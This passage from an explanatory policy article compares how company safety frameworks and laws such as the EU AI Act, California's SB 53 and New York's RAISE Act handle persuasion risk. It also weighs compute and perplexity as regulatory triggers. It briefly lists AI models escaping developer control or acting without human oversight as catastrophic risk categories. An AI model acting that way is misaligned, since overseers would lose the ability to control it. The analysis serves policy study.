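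OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, does list harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, next to hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It sets tiers of increasing capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three but not for manipulation, which it again prefers to handle by monitoring models after release.

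The two documents also set very different thresholds for harm. The legal one starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the 2025 framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The law can therefore require OpenAI to consider a risk that is too small for its own framework, such as a $5 billion fraud.

### What the laws count

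The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and can consider its benchmark results, number of parameters, training data and the kinds of input and output it handles.

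The Commission can also consider reach. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion but sets no threshold. This is the clearest case of a law treating reach as a measure of danger. But the number of business users is a crude indicator of persuasion risk, because a companion app could have no business customers and still talk to millions of lonely people every day.

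The Act also bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and it classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. These rules depend on a system's methods, effects or purpose, so they can apply to a small model. They are much harder to enforce against a general chatbot that nobody officially intended for politics.

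The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament had objected when a draft made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Its definition of manipulation covers influence on large populations and on high-stakes decision-makers. Including decision-makers is important because manipulating them can cause harm without reaching many people. OpenAI's framework describes manipulation in terms of influence operations, elections and public opinion but doesn't mention individual decision-makers, so a company could comply in good faith and still look mainly for mass propaganda.

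California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder, extortion or theft if a person did it.

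Election interference therefore falls outside the law's definition, however effective it is. So does most fraud. If a criminal used a chatbot to take $2,000 from each of a million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a person would have directed the scheme, and a court might count a million incidents instead of one.

The legislature's 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act used a somewhat different definition, counting 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from autonomous conduct that would be a crime. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law. Neither version made persuasion a separate category.

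| Rules | What triggers duties | Persuasion | What they mostly leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk level in four areas | Tracked, with four levels | Gradual harms such as job losses |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI research | Left to usage rules and monitoring | Damage to elections and public trust |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Abilities in weapons, hacking, AI research and manipulation | Has a threshold | Gradual harms |
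| Anthropic, 2025 | Abilities in weapons and AI research | No threshold | Damage to elections and public trust |
| EU AI Act and Code | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation | One of four risks to assess | Most harms from smaller models |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for large companies | Not a category | Elections and most fraud |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Not a category | Elections and most fraud |

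### For and against compute as a trigger

The laws use training compute to decide which developers have to look for harm, not as evidence that a model is harmful. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so the duties can begin before the model exists. It is also a single number that doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. A compute threshold exempts most universities and small companies, which rarely use that much. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, it gets some unnecessary testing, but that is a small problem compared with missing a dangerous one.

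The disadvantage is that compute can miss dangerous models, and persuasion is where it does worst. The small Llama model that became as persuasive as an early GPT-4o has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ calculations

which is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The reward model that made it so persuasive needed very little extra. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a propagandist could make this kind of change without coming near that line.

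California's training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's, but on the trend found by Hackenburg and colleagues, that gap corresponds to only about 1.6 points of attitude shift, less than half of what new post-training added to GPT-4o. The gap does affect who is covered. By Meta's own figure, Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

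Compute is a better indicator of hacking ability, which follows general capability more closely, but it becomes less reliable as developers get more capability from less compute. Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold to keep up, but the law would then cover many harmless models. It is probably better to keep the threshold and add other ways to cover a model, as the EU has done by letting the Commission designate models below it. That only helps if the Commission finds the dangerous small models, which nobody has to report under the compute rule.

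In its first framework, OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. The second condition covers some advances that compute doesn't measure, although someone has to recognise the breakthrough first.

### A proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different general trigger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for shared capability thresholds that companies could pass only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. It proposes basing them on perplexity, together with other tests, and calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

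perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

Perplexity measures the trained model, so unlike compute it can reflect improvements from better methods or data. But it has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Post-training could also make a model much more persuasive without making it any better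 at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity, like compute, would probably not reflect the change.

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria for going further to focus on how well people can monitor the model, rather than rely on perplexity alone. This measures control rather than ability, so it would be useful even if people disagreed about which ability is most dangerous.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants mandatory tests focused on biology, hacking, loss of control and national security, and a regulator that could ban the release of a model found to be too dangerous. Persuasion isn't on that list, though a regulator could perhaps treat a foreign influence campaign as a national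 security risk.
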